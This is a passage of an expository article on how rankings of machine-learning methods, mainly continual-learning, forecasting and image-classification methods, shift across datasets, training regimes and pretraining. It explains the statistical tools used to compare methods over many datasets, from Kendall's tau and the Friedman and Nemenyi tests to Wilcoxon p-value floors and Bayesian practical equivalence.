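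Suppose two imaginary methods have these accuracies on four datasets:

| Dataset | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | +10 |
| 2 | 70 | 62 | +8 |
| 3 | 60 | 63 | −3 |
| 4 | 50 | 53 | −3 |
| Average | 67.5 | 64.5 | +3 |

A is 3 points ahead on average but loses on half of the datasets. Its lead on any dataset d splits into two parts:

lead(d) = average lead + interaction(d)

The interaction between method and dataset is +7, +5, −6 and −6 here. If it never fell below −3, A would never lose, though its lead would still vary.

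A large average lead is more likely than a small one to hold on a fifth dataset, if the spread across datasets is the same. A's leads on the four datasets have a standard deviation of about 7 points. If its leads on further datasets followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation and a mean of 3 points, A would lose on about a third of them. With a mean of 15 points, it would lose on about 2%.

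A method's score varies between training runs, so measured interactions also contain noise. Researchers need several runs on each dataset to tell real interactions from this noise.

### Kendall's tau

With more than two methods, researchers need a measure of how well whole rankings agree. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of methods and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

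where C is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree and D the number on which they disagree, if there are no ties. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and opposite rankings have a τ of −1. The share of pairs that agree is (1 + τ)/2.

*Same Methods, Different Rankings* compares five continual-learning methods in the task-incremental scenario: online elastic weight consolidation (EWC), synaptic intelligence (SI), learning without forgetting (LwF), Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) and "DER". SI, like EWC, penalises changes to important weights. For DER, the paper cites Dynamically Expandable Representation but describes a method that replays stored outputs, which is how dark experience replay works. It is unclear which of the two the researchers ran.

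These are the average accuracies on two of their datasets when they trained only the last two blocks of the network:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Rank | Fashion MNIST | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DER" | 0.71 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| LwF | 0.70 | 2 | 0.90 | 5 |
| SI | 0.61 | 3 | 0.93 | 3 |
| Online EWC | 0.59 | 4 | 0.91 | 4 |
| GEM | 0.55 | 5 | 0.96 | 2 |

The rankings agree on five of the ten pairs of methods. DER beats the other four methods on both datasets, and SI beats EWC on both. The other five pairs, all of which involve LwF or GEM, change order. So τ = (5 − 5)/10 = 0, the average for two random rankings.

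The same method nevertheless wins on both datasets in the table. Across all five datasets and all five choices of how many layers to train, DER had the highest average accuracy, alone or tied, in 24 of 25 combinations. The choice of best method is therefore fairly stable, but whether GEM improves on LwF depends on which of the two datasets in the table is used.

### How many layers to train

The study mainly tested whether the ranking depends on how much of the network is trained. The researchers trained the last one, two, three, six or all eight blocks of layers in a ResNet-18 and froze the rest. They ran every method on 11 task orders per dataset, ranked the methods in each regime, and computed τ for each pair of regimes.

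Averaged over orders, τ ranged from 0.49 on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes) to 0.79 on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). This means about one pair of methods in four changed order between regimes on Fashion MNIST, and about one in ten on KMNIST. Rankings disagreed most between training only the last block and training the whole network. On CIFAR-100, GEM tied for last place with an accuracy of 0.52 when only the last block was trained, but reached 0.71 and overtook EWC (0.65) and SI (0.63) when the whole network was trained.

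The researchers attribute such changes to the directions in which the weights can move. Freezing a layer blocks both the updates that would fit the new task and those that would protect the old ones, and the balance between these effects depends on the method. On Fashion MNIST, LwF's forgetting rose from 0.10 with one trainable block to 0.21 with all eight, while DER's rose only from 0.04 to 0.06.

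The experiments probably overstate how much the choice of layers matters by itself, because the researchers kept all other settings fixed, including the learning rate and the strength of each penalty. A penalty that suits one trainable block may be too weak or too strong for eight, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain some of the reordering.

Chance probably explains some of the disagreement too. Four of the five datasets are small greyscale image sets with two classes per task, and some scores on them are close to the maximum. On MNIST with the whole network trainable, LwF scored 0.99 and "DER" 1.00, so a change of order between them would mean little. Two sets of runs in the same regime would rarely give a τ of exactly 1. The study doesn't make that comparison, so it is unclear how much disagreement is normal.

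The frozen layers also kept their random initial values. People usually freeze layers that have already learned useful features, and doing so may favour different methods.

### Changing the pretrained network

*Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual Learning?* (Lee, Zhong and Wang, 2022) compares nine methods with and without pretraining in online class-incremental learning. Each dataset was split into 20 tasks, and replay methods could store 1,000 images. The table shows accuracy (%) for four of the methods. iCaRL stores a small set of images for each class and penalizes changes in the network's outputs. SCR trains the network to give images of the same class similar features.

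| Method | CIFAR-100, from scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained | Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | Birds, from scratch | Birds, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 25.8 | 51.9 | 33.9 | 67.9 | 5.6 | 43.0 |
| iCaRL | 14.3 | 56.6 | 11.6 | 72.4 | 1.8 | 40.0 |
| GDumb | 9.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 | 40.0 | 4.5 | 38.6 |
| Experience replay (ER) | 9.1 | 43.7 | 8.6 | 56.9 | 1.2 | 21.1 |

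SCR was far ahead of iCaRL on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet when both methods started from scratch, but iCaRL won on both datasets with a pretrained network. SCR stayed ahead on the bird photographs. Someone who tested only networks trained from scratch would therefore have picked the weaker method for pretrained networks on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet.

Yet 32 of the 36 pairs among all nine methods on CIFAR-100 kept their order, which gives a τ of 0.78. The change of winner was one of the four exceptions. τ gives a swap at the top the same weight as a swap at the bottom, so it can be high when the winner changes and zero when the winner stays the same, as with "DER".

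Part of the effect may come from differences other than the starting weights. The pretrained network was wider than the one trained from scratch, and for CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet the researchers also enlarged the images.

Overlap between the pretraining data and the test classes may also have affected the results. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, and Mini-ImageNet consists of 100 ImageNet classes. Lee, Zhong and Wang included this dataset to represent a stream that closely resembles the pretraining data. iCaRL's largest gain, 61 points, was on Mini-ImageNet, but the overlap can't fully explain why iCaRL overtook SCR, since it also did so on CIFAR-100.

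The kind of pretraining also affects the ranking. On CIFAR-100 with a larger network pretrained on ImageNet, iCaRL scored 59.2% and GDumb 57.4%. With CLIP, a network of similar size trained to match web images with their captions, GDumb still scored 55.1%, but iCaRL fell to 26.1% and varied by 12 points between runs.

Some of the largest interactions in these results are unrelated to pretraining. With the same pretrained network, GDumb beat ER by about 18 points on the bird photographs and lost to it by 17 on Mini-ImageNet. Memory size probably explains much of the reversal, because GDumb learns only from its stored images, and 1,000 images are about 18% of the bird stream but only 2% of Mini-ImageNet. A rule such as "GDumb works when the memory holds a good share of the stream" would be more useful than an average over the two datasets.

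### Data that change over time

Most of the streams above were made by splitting up an image collection. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) instead used data that had changed naturally over the years. They trained 13 methods on the earlier part of each dataset and tested them on the later part. These included continual learning methods, such as sequential fine-tuning and EWC, and methods that try to learn patterns that stay valid over time. The baseline was ordinary training on all the earlier data mixed together.

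The table shows average accuracy (%) on the later data for six tasks. For deaths in hospital, it instead shows the chance (%) that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived.

| Task | Ordinary training | Fine-tuning | EWC | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in school portraits | 79.5 | 82.0 | 80.1 | SWA (84.3) |
| Land use in satellite images | 54.1 | 44.3 | 44.0 | Ordinary training (54.1) |
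| Return to hospital within 15 days | 61.3 | 62.2 | 66.4 | EWC (66.4) |
| Death in hospital | 72.9 | 63.4 | 62.1 | CORAL-T (78.0) |
| Topic of a news headline | 70.4 | 69.6 | 69.4 | mixup (71.2) |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | 45.9 | 50.3 | 50.4 | EWC (50.4) |

SWA averages a network's weights from different points in training, CORAL-T makes features from different periods resemble each other, and mixup trains on blends of examples. Five different methods rank first on at least one of the six tasks. EWC beats ordinary training on three tasks and loses to it on three, so its average is a poor guide to its performance on any one task.

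Yao and colleagues tuned every method separately for each task, using only data from the training period, so these reversals don't come from settings that failed to carry over between tasks. Noise better explains some of them. Ordinary training's score on hospital deaths varied by about 9 points between runs. Its score varied by only 0.3 points on satellite images, where EWC was 10 points behind, and by 1.0 point on research papers, where EWC was 4.5 points ahead.

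EWC's win on research papers is also weak evidence that its penalty helps, because fine-tuning without any protection against forgetting scored almost the same. Yao and colleagues note that training in time order biases a model towards the latest periods, which helps when the future resembles them. They found no method that was consistently more robust than ordinary training.

The winner also depends on the metric. On the school portraits, SWA had the best average over the later years, but fine-tuning had the best score in the worst period, with 69.6% to SWA's 67.9%. These results come from models that stop learning when the test period starts. Yao and colleagues also tested models that keep training, each time on the periods just ahead, and most of the findings were the same.

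### Forecasting models without a champion

Long-term forecasting models use past measurements, such as electricity use, to predict hundreds of steps ahead. They usually train once, so they aren't continual learners, but researchers have tested their rankings unusually thoroughly. Papers introducing a new model often report that it wins a large majority of comparisons. In their own papers, PatchTST had the lowest squared error in 87.5% of comparisons, TimeMixer in up to 93.8% and TimeXer in 85.7%.

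In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) retested these three models alongside iTransformer and DLinear, a much simpler linear model. They tuned all five models and trained more than 3,500 networks on 14 datasets. The models' average ranks by squared error were between 2.93 and 3.21, close to the 3 that five equally good models would each average.

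Average error still seemed to favour iTransformer, with 0.57 against 0.71 for TimeXer, 0.74 for PatchTST and 0.80 for DLinear. Almost all of this lead came from a single dataset, MotorImagery, where iTransformer's error was less than half that of any other model. Without it, the four averages were between 0.48 and 0.51. (TimeMixer failed to converge on another dataset, which made its average useless.)

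In a smaller test on six datasets, Brigato and colleagues left out one of the four forecast lengths at a time. TimeXer came first twice, iTransformer once and DLinear once.

Grouping similar datasets can also change how often a method appears to win. The paper that introduced iTransformer averaged its results on four closely related datasets into one, which raised the model's share of wins from 33.3% to 71.4%. This is reasonable, since four versions of the same data shouldn't count as four independent wins, but it makes the share of wins depend heavily on a decision that readers may not notice.

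Rankings that change across datasets would be less of a problem if researchers could predict which model suits which data. Earlier benchmark studies recommended linear models for time series without clear patterns and transformers for series with clear patterns. Brigato and colleagues compared PatchTST, a transformer, with DLinear, a linear model, on one dataset of each kind, and PatchTST won on both. This result shows how little support the advice has, though two datasets are far too few to refute it.

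The researchers combined iTransformer and PatchTST into a new model, iPatch, and the narrower claim that it improves on iTransformer did hold up. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets, but it beat each of the other four models on only seven or eight.

The journal version by Brigato et al. (2026), *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, still calls for reproducible tuning and statistical tests. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* attributes contradictory results to design differences that researchers treat as implementation details. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) criticises the fixed set of datasets, forecast lengths and error measures, arguing that doing well on it risks becoming the goal.

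### Rankings in ordinary image classification

The best evidence that rankings can hold comes from ordinary image classification, where a model trains on all the data at once. By 2019, researchers had competed on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade and had often tuned their models on them, so many of the gains could have been specific to those images.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets. They took images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested existing models that spanned a decade of research. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order of the models barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy followed a straight line:

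new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

A model with 93% accuracy on the original test set would get about 84.5% on the new one, and a model with 96% would get about 89.5%, so the gap between them grows from 3 points to 5. If the later models had improved by overfitting to the old test images, the gap should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original ImageNet scores by choosing only the easiest candidate images.

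Some models with similar scores did change rank. The model ranked first on the original ImageNet images came third on the new ones, and the model ranked fourth came first. The two models' original scores were only 0.4 points apart.

Recht and colleagues kept the same classes and sources in their new test sets and didn't retrain the models on different data. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) changed all three in *ImageNot*, a dataset as large as ImageNet that they built from captioned web images, with 1,000 different classes and no human labelling. They trained nine well-known architectures on it from scratch, ranging from AlexNet to recent transformers, with the same small set of hyperparameters to tune and an equal budget for each.

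The accuracies were much lower, about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the models ranked in the same order (τ = 1). Two random rankings of nine models have a 1 in 362,880 chance of matching. The size of each improvement over earlier models was also similar on both datasets. This is strong evidence that a decade of progress on ImageNet did not depend on its particular images, classes or labelling method. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that ImageNet rankings are also largely consistent between different accuracy measures.

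Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, reached a less favourable result. They took 19 networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further, with extensive tuning, on six datasets collected for practical purposes. Better ImageNet models generally did better when weak early models such as AlexNet were included, but most of the advantage disappeared among models above 70% on ImageNet. Ten extra points on ImageNet went with about 2.9 extra points on microscope images of proteins, 1.1 on photographs from wildlife cameras, and half a point or less on skin cancer, crop disease, eye disease and satellite images.

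A dataset on which every model is already near the maximum would produce the same pattern, so Fang and colleagues checked whether there was room for improvement. On the eye-disease images there was. Stronger random distortion of the training images raised the score by 0.03 without a change of architecture, and the winner of the public competition had reached 0.936. With stronger distortion, larger images and extra training data, ResNet-50 scored 0.896, while ResNet-152, which is larger and does better on ImageNet, scored 0.890.

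Salaudeen and Hardt's ImageNot is also much larger than the practical datasets used by Fang and colleagues, with about a million training images compared with 3,000 to 46,000. Fang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tuggener and others trained 500 architectures on several datasets. Accuracy on these datasets correlated poorly with ImageNet accuracy when the models were trained from scratch, and more strongly when they were pretrained. Rankings therefore seem most stable when the datasets are large and the models differ a lot.

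### Why learning in sequence may differ

One reason to expect less stable rankings in continual learning is that the gaps between methods are small. The nine architectures in *ImageNot* span 28 points on ImageNet, an average of 3.5 points between neighbours. The newest continual-learning methods often differ by only a point or two, as the prompt methods did when Cha and Cho tested them on new data. Methods that close together change order even in ordinary classification.

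Large gaps between kinds of methods hold up much better. In the experiments by Lee, Zhong and Wang with a pretrained network, the same five methods, all of which store images, did best on all three datasets: iCaRL, SCR, GDumb, ER and MIR. A-GEM and an online version of EWC took the last two places each time.

Continual-learning methods also have more settings that can interact with the data. Salaudeen and Hardt could tune the same few hyperparameters for every architecture, which is harder when one method has a penalty, another has a memory and a third adds a new network for each task.

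Task order is another source of variation, which ordinary training avoids by shuffling the data. On Fashion MNIST with the whole network trainable, LwF scored 0.82, EWC 0.85 and SI 0.87, but the standard deviation across task orders was between 0.04 and 0.06 for each, so a single order could easily have put any of the three first. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation was about 0.02 or less, and LwF's 15-point lead over EWC was too large for task order to explain.

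These differences also build up over a stream, because after the first task two methods no longer start from the same network. Korte and colleagues therefore warn that results from different set-ups are not directly comparable, even for the same method.

Stable rankings are still possible. In Cha and Cho's two-phase test, Dynamically Expandable Representation stayed ahead in almost every comparison on new data. A continual-learning version of *ImageNot* would test stability more thoroughly by training methods from the past decade on a large stream with unfamiliar classes, several task orders and the same tuning budget for each method.

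## How should results on many datasets be combined?

When a method leads on some datasets and trails on others, its average lead estimates how far ahead it would be on a new dataset. The precision of that estimate depends mostly on the number of datasets, and extra training runs on the same dataset help much less.

Researchers usually repeat a run with several random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. Agreement between seeds shows that a result repeats on one dataset. It is weak evidence about other datasets, because part of any lead comes from the interaction between method and dataset. Suppose a method's lead varies between datasets with a standard deviation of σ_D, and between seeds on one dataset with σ_S. The average lead over N datasets, with S seeds on each, then has a standard error of

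√(σ_D²/N + σ_S²/(N·S))

If a method's gain has a standard deviation of 4 points across datasets (σ_D) and 2 points across seeds (σ_S), thirty seeds on one dataset estimate the mean gain across datasets with a standard error of 4.0 points. Three seeds on each of ten datasets also take thirty runs, but the standard error falls to 1.3 points. Adding seeds on the same datasets reduces only the part of the error that comes from variation across seeds.

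*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) set out procedures that many researchers still follow. In these procedures, the sample size is the number of datasets, regardless of how many runs or examples produced each score. The runs only need to make each score reliable.

### One stream made of five datasets

Yoon (2026), in *Neural Subspace Reallocation*, reports a "cross-dataset generalization" test of a continual-learning method, NSR. NSR freezes a pretrained network, trains small add-on modules for each task, and stores them in compressed form for reuse when a similar task arrives. The test joins five datasets into one stream: CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN (digits from street-view photographs), Fashion MNIST and KMNIST. Each dataset is one task. Yoon ran four methods on this stream with three seeds:

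| Method | Final accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| NSR | 0.665 ± 0.036 | −0.024 |
| PEARL | 0.646 ± 0.020 | −0.033 |
| Gradient rule | 0.581 ± 0.017 | −0.218 |
| EWC-inspired rule | 0.572 ± 0.032 | −0.243 |

Yoon concludes that NSR's advantage "is not specific to a particular dataset structure". But one network learned all five datasets in turn, so its accuracy on each depends on the others. The sample is therefore one stream, and the ± figures show how scores on that stream vary between seeds. To get five separate results, Yoon would have had to split each dataset into tasks and run it as its own stream.

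The table does support the narrower claim that NSR and PEARL beat the two simple rules on this stream, since both rules trail by more than six points. NSR leads PEARL by 1.9 points, but with three seeds the standard error of that difference is about 2.4, so the lead could easily be chance.

Results differ on Yoon's other main benchmark, the Split CIFAR-100 stream. NSR scored 0.405 there, while a rule that simply rotates which modules are trained scored 0.431 with less forgetting. PEARL came last of eight methods on Split CIFAR-100 but second on the five-dataset stream. The five-dataset table omits both the rotation rule and the version of NSR that Yoon finally recommends, which has no learned controller.

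### The trouble with average accuracy

With several separate datasets, the obvious summary is the mean accuracy. Here are two imaginary methods on three streams of unequal difficulty:

| Stream | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99 | 98 |
| Medium | 96 | 92 |
| Hard | 40 | 50 |
| Average | 78.3 | 80.0 |

B has the higher average because of its ten-point lead on the hard stream, but A makes half as many errors as B on the other two. Taking the geometric mean of the error-rate ratios instead would show A making about a third fewer errors than B. Which method is better overall depends on whether a point of accuracy is worth the same at 98% as at 50%, and that can't be determined from the data.

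A single unusual dataset can also dominate the mean, as MotorImagery did in the forecasting comparison by Brigato and colleagues. Demšar accepts averages when the datasets are closely related, such as records of one disease from several hospitals, but recommends ranks for unrelated datasets.

### Average ranks and the critical difference

The researcher ranks the methods on each dataset, with 1 for the best and shared ranks for ties, and then averages each method's ranks over the datasets. Suppose five imaginary methods have these average ranks over ten datasets:

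| Method | V | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

If all five were equally good, each would average about 3. The Friedman test measures how far the average ranks R_j depart from that:

χ² = [12N / (k(k+1))] · [Σ R_j² − k(k+1)²/4]

where k is the number of methods and N the number of datasets. Here it gives 4 × (49.36 − 45) = 17.4. Demšar prefers a corrected version,

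F = (N−1)χ² / (N(k−1) − χ²)

which gives 7.0. Values above about 2.6 would arise less than 5% of the time if the methods were equal, so at least some of them differ.

The Nemenyi test then compares the methods in pairs. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

CD = q · √(k(k+1)/(6N))

The square root is the standard deviation of the gap between two average ranks when every ordering is equally likely. The factor q grows with the number of methods, because more pairs give chance more opportunities to produce a large gap. For five methods at the 5% level, q is 2.728, so with ten datasets

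CD = 2.728 × √(30/60) = 1.93

V ranks significantly ahead of Y (by 2.0) and Z (by 2.6), and W ranks significantly ahead of Z (by 2.0). The other seven pairs remain undecided. A paper that introduced V could claim that V beats two of the other four methods, but it would need about 104 datasets to establish the 0.6-rank gap between V and W. Researchers often draw the result as a critical difference diagram, which places the methods on a line by average rank and joins those whose ranks don't differ significantly.

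The critical difference grows quickly as methods are added. With ten methods and ten datasets it is 4.3 ranks, and with ten drift detectors and 16 streams, the size of the comparison by Iovine and colleagues, it would be 3.4. *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) follows Demšar's procedure on a scale that few continual-learning papers could match. Even with that many datasets, the critical difference would be about 1.9 ranks.

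Demšar's example shows that the choice of test can change the conclusion. It compares four versions of C4.5, a decision-tree program, on 14 datasets. The Friedman test detects a difference among them, but the Nemenyi test can't identify which pairs differ, because the largest gap in average rank is 1.18 and the critical difference is 1.25. If the researcher had planned only to compare the three tuned versions with the untuned one, there would be three comparisons instead of six, and the Holm procedure, a less strict test, would find two of the three better. Most papers on a new method need only this kind of comparison, between the new method and each old one.

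### The Wilcoxon test and its floor

For two methods, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The researcher ranks the datasets by the size of the difference in score, ignoring its sign, and adds up the ranks of the wins and losses separately. If the methods are equally good, the two sums should be similar. In the C4.5 example, the version with one tuned setting had a sum of 93 and the untuned version had 12. With 14 datasets, the difference is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum is 21 or less.

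The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the methods were equally good. In that case each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so N datasets have 2^N equally likely patterns of wins and losses. The most extreme result is a clean sweep, and a two-sided test counts a sweep by either method. The smallest possible p-value is therefore

p_min = 2 / 2^N

The smallest two-sided p-value possible in an exact Wilcoxon signed-rank test is 0.0625 with five datasets and 0.031 with six. A method that wins by 30 points on each of five datasets therefore can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold. With six datasets, it must win on all of them, because losing even one by the smallest margin gives p = 0.0625.

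Demšar's table for the sign test, which only counts wins, could mislead readers. It lists five wins out of five as significant at the 5% level in a two-tailed test, but the exact two-sided probability is 0.0625. The table's values fit a one-sided test, which is legitimate only if the researcher would have ignored the old method winning on every dataset.

The floor rises when a paper makes several comparisons. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, and the Holm procedure applies the same threshold to the smallest p-value. The minimum number of datasets is then:

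| Comparisons | Threshold for the smallest p | Datasets needed |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 0.05 | 6 |
| A new method against four old ones | 0.0125 | 8 |
| All ten pairs among five methods | 0.005 | 9 |
| 27 comparisons | 0.0019 | 11 |

A method reaches these minimums only if it never loses. In *When Does Oversampling Help?*, Awad and Sengar (2026) made 27 comparisons on six synthetic streams. Six were significant, all with p = 0.031. Awad and Sengar did not correct for multiple comparisons, noting that no result could have stayed significant because 0.031 is the lowest p-value possible with six streams.

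A paper with five datasets should report all five differences, with the spread over seeds for each, and should not run a significance test across datasets. Readers can learn more from five consistent ten-point leads than from a p-value that could not have been small.

### Ranks discard the size of a gain

A win by 0.01 points and a win by 50 points count the same in an average rank. The Wilcoxon test uses the order of the differences but not their sizes. A method could therefore rank first through many tiny wins and still fail badly on a few datasets.

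Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, propose to multiply each rank by a weight:

w = (best score − worst score) / (own score − worst score)

The best method on a dataset has a weight of 1, and the weight grows as a method approaches the worst. The formula would divide by zero for the worst method itself, so that method receives the largest of the other weights plus the widest gap between neighbouring weights. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, method A narrowly loses to B on 20 datasets and beats it by far on 20 others. The last two columns below follow from the formulas:

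| Method | Accuracy, first 20 | Accuracy, other 20 | Average rank | MARS score | MARS score without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 9.8 | |

MARS separates A from B, which ordinary ranks don't, but the separation depends on C. If C is left out, the worse of the two methods on each dataset has a weight of 2 whatever the margin, and A and B tie again. A researcher could also change B's score by replacing C with a weaker or stronger method.

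Another scenario compares eight methods on 40 simulated datasets. One method has an underlying accuracy of 0.92 and another 0.85, and each method's score varies randomly by about 0.02. The weaker method would win on fewer than one dataset in 100, yet the difference between the two is not significant under MARS. This looks more like a failure to detect a clear and consistent gap than a strength, though Rajabinasab and colleagues present it as a strength because the two methods could in principle swap places. The evidence for MARS consists of six invented scenarios, and its designers acknowledge that the result still depends on which datasets the researcher selects.

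A simpler remedy is to print the sizes of the differences next to the ranks. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) proposes a grid that shows, for each pair of methods, the mean difference, the counts of wins, ties and losses, and the Wilcoxon p-value. On 108 time-series datasets, the classifier MultiROCKET beat its predecessor ROCKET by 1.2 points on average, with 63 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses (p = 0.002). The gain is real but modest, and ROCKET is still the better choice on about a third of the datasets. The grid sorts methods by average accuracy, so unequal difficulty across datasets affects its order but not the win counts.

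### Another competitor can change the result

A method's average rank depends on which other methods are in the table. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) gives an example with 20 datasets. A scores 50 and B scores 80 on ten of them, and the scores are reversed on the other ten. Any sensible test comparing only A and B gives p = 1. The paper then adds three methods that all score between A and B on the first ten datasets. On the last ten, two of the three beat both A and B, and the third is worse than both. A's average rank becomes 4.0 and B's becomes 2.5. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the significance threshold of 1.4, so B now counts as significantly better than A, although neither method's scores have changed.

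The same thing can happen by accident when a paper includes weakened versions of its own method, as papers often do to show which parts matter. Suppose a new method and an old one each win on half of the datasets, and the table also includes three weakened versions of the new one. Where the old method wins, the new one is second. Where the new method wins, its weakened versions also beat the old one, which drops to fifth. The new method's average rank is then 1.5 and the old one's is 3.0, although each beats the other equally often.

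Adding methods to a comparison can also hide a real difference between two of them. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, one method was better than another by 1.5 standard deviations. A sign test on 20 datasets detected this difference 94% of the time. With three much stronger methods in the comparison, the average-rank test detected it less than 5% of the time. Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair with the Wilcoxon or sign test, which use only the scores of those two methods.

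That removes most of the problem, but the correction for multiple comparisons brings some of it back, because the threshold for each pair depends on the p-values of the others. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues took four time-series classifiers and added each possible group of four from 19 others in turn. The original four classifiers' scores stayed the same, but the Holm procedure gave four different patterns of significance among them. The most common pattern appeared with 1,876 of the 3,876 groups and the rarest with 123.

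Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues therefore drop the correction. They point out that a proper correction would also have to count every variant that researchers tried and discarded, which is impractical. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili insist on keeping the correction. Without it, ten independent comparisons between equal methods would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The disagreement matters less for a paper about one new method if the researchers choose the main rival in advance. They can then test the new method against that rival without a correction and report the other comparisons descriptively.

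### Related streams are not separate evidence

All these tests assume that the datasets are independent. Awad and Sengar's experiments show what can go wrong when they aren't. When labels arrive late, a stream learner can train on other examples while one waits for its label, then predict the waiting example again. They tested whether oversampling, which gives the learner extra examples of a rare class, increases the gain from this second prediction.

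The six synthetic streams all come from the SEA generator. They have the same length and drift at the midpoint from the same first concept to the same second one, differing only in the speed of the drift and the share of the rare class. A method that suits SEA will probably do well on all six, so six wins are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

The results on real data support this suspicion. UOB, a resampling method, had the best score on the synthetic streams at every delay, but its score was worth the extra training on only one of the six real streams. Another promising method, VFC-SMOTE combined with a nearest-neighbour classifier, wasn't worth the extra training on any of them.

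For the real streams, Awad and Sengar pooled the results over three label delays, which gives up to 18 cases from six datasets. Only one of the nine comparisons was significant. In that comparison, oversampling increased the gain for naive Bayes in all 15 of the cases they counted (p = 0.0001). But those 15 cases are five datasets at three delays each. With datasets as the unit, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so this result would not be significant. Awad and Sengar also kept only the cases where the second prediction had helped the oversampling method, which biases the comparison in its favour.

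The sensible procedure is to average over the delays within each dataset and then test across datasets. Streams from one generator, or subsets of one image collection, should likewise count as one dataset. Dynamically Expandable Representation came first in nine of Cha and Cho's ten comparisons, but these used parts of only two image collections, CIFAR and ImageNet. A sign test that treated them as ten independent datasets would give p = 0.02 and overstate the evidence. The consistent lead is still informative about those two collections.

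### Choosing the datasets can mean choosing the winner

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked about 55 models on every possible set of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks. Six different models came first across the 70 sets, and the top three differed across almost 60 of them. Many of the models were variants of the same architecture, so the top places probably changed more easily than they would among very different methods.

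A continual-learning benchmark with few tasks has the same weakness even when only two methods are compared. Elastic weight consolidation and ordinary training each did better on three of the six tasks in Yao and colleagues' experiments, so a paper that used only three of those tasks could have reported that either method was better on all of them.

Dehghani and colleagues are most worried about fields without an agreed set of benchmarks, such as recommender systems and reinforcement learning, where researchers can choose tests that suit their method. They also object to averaging across tasks, because it favours all-round models over one that excels at the single task a user needs.

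The choice of datasets seems to matter more than the method of combining their results. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) reanalyses an existing benchmark study while varying four choices: the datasets, the performance measure, the treatment of missing scores, and the way of combining scores into one ranking. The datasets and the measure explained much of the variation in the rankings, while the other two had considerably smaller but not negligible effects. Rankings also varied more when there were fewer datasets. Switching from average accuracy to average ranks on the same three datasets therefore probably leaves the larger source of variation in place.

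Running every method on many streams takes a lot of compute. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) treats this as the problem of finding a small group of datasets that ranks methods in the same order as a large pool. This could reduce the compute needed for continual-learning comparisons, but a small group can only be as representative as the pool it came from. In any paper, researchers can also fix the list of datasets before they see results and recompute the ranking with each dataset left out in turn, both of which take less compute.

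### Practical equivalence

Two different methods almost never have exactly the same accuracy, so with enough data a significance test will detect a difference even if it is too small to matter. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) proposes a Bayesian comparison that takes the size of the difference into account. The researcher first sets a region of practical equivalence, for example a difference of less than one point of accuracy in either direction. The analysis starts from a spread of plausible values for the true difference and updates it with the results. It then gives the probabilities that the first method is better by more than that margin, that the second is, and that the two are practically equivalent.

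One study compared naive Bayes with AODE, a more elaborate related classifier, on 54 datasets. On a squash dataset, the ordinary significance test was inconclusive (p = 0.30). The Bayesian analysis gave a 79% chance that AODE was better by more than one percentage point, a 13% chance that naive Bayes was better by that much, and a 9% chance that the two were equivalent. On a hepatitis dataset, the ordinary test found a significant difference (p = 0.048), but the Bayesian analysis gave a probability of nearly 100% that the two were equivalent.

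Benavoli and colleagues chose starting assumptions that make the Bayesian version's probabilities match the ordinary test's p-values numerically, so it extracts no more information from the data. Its advantage is that it gives the probability that one method is better than the other, which is what a reader wants to know.

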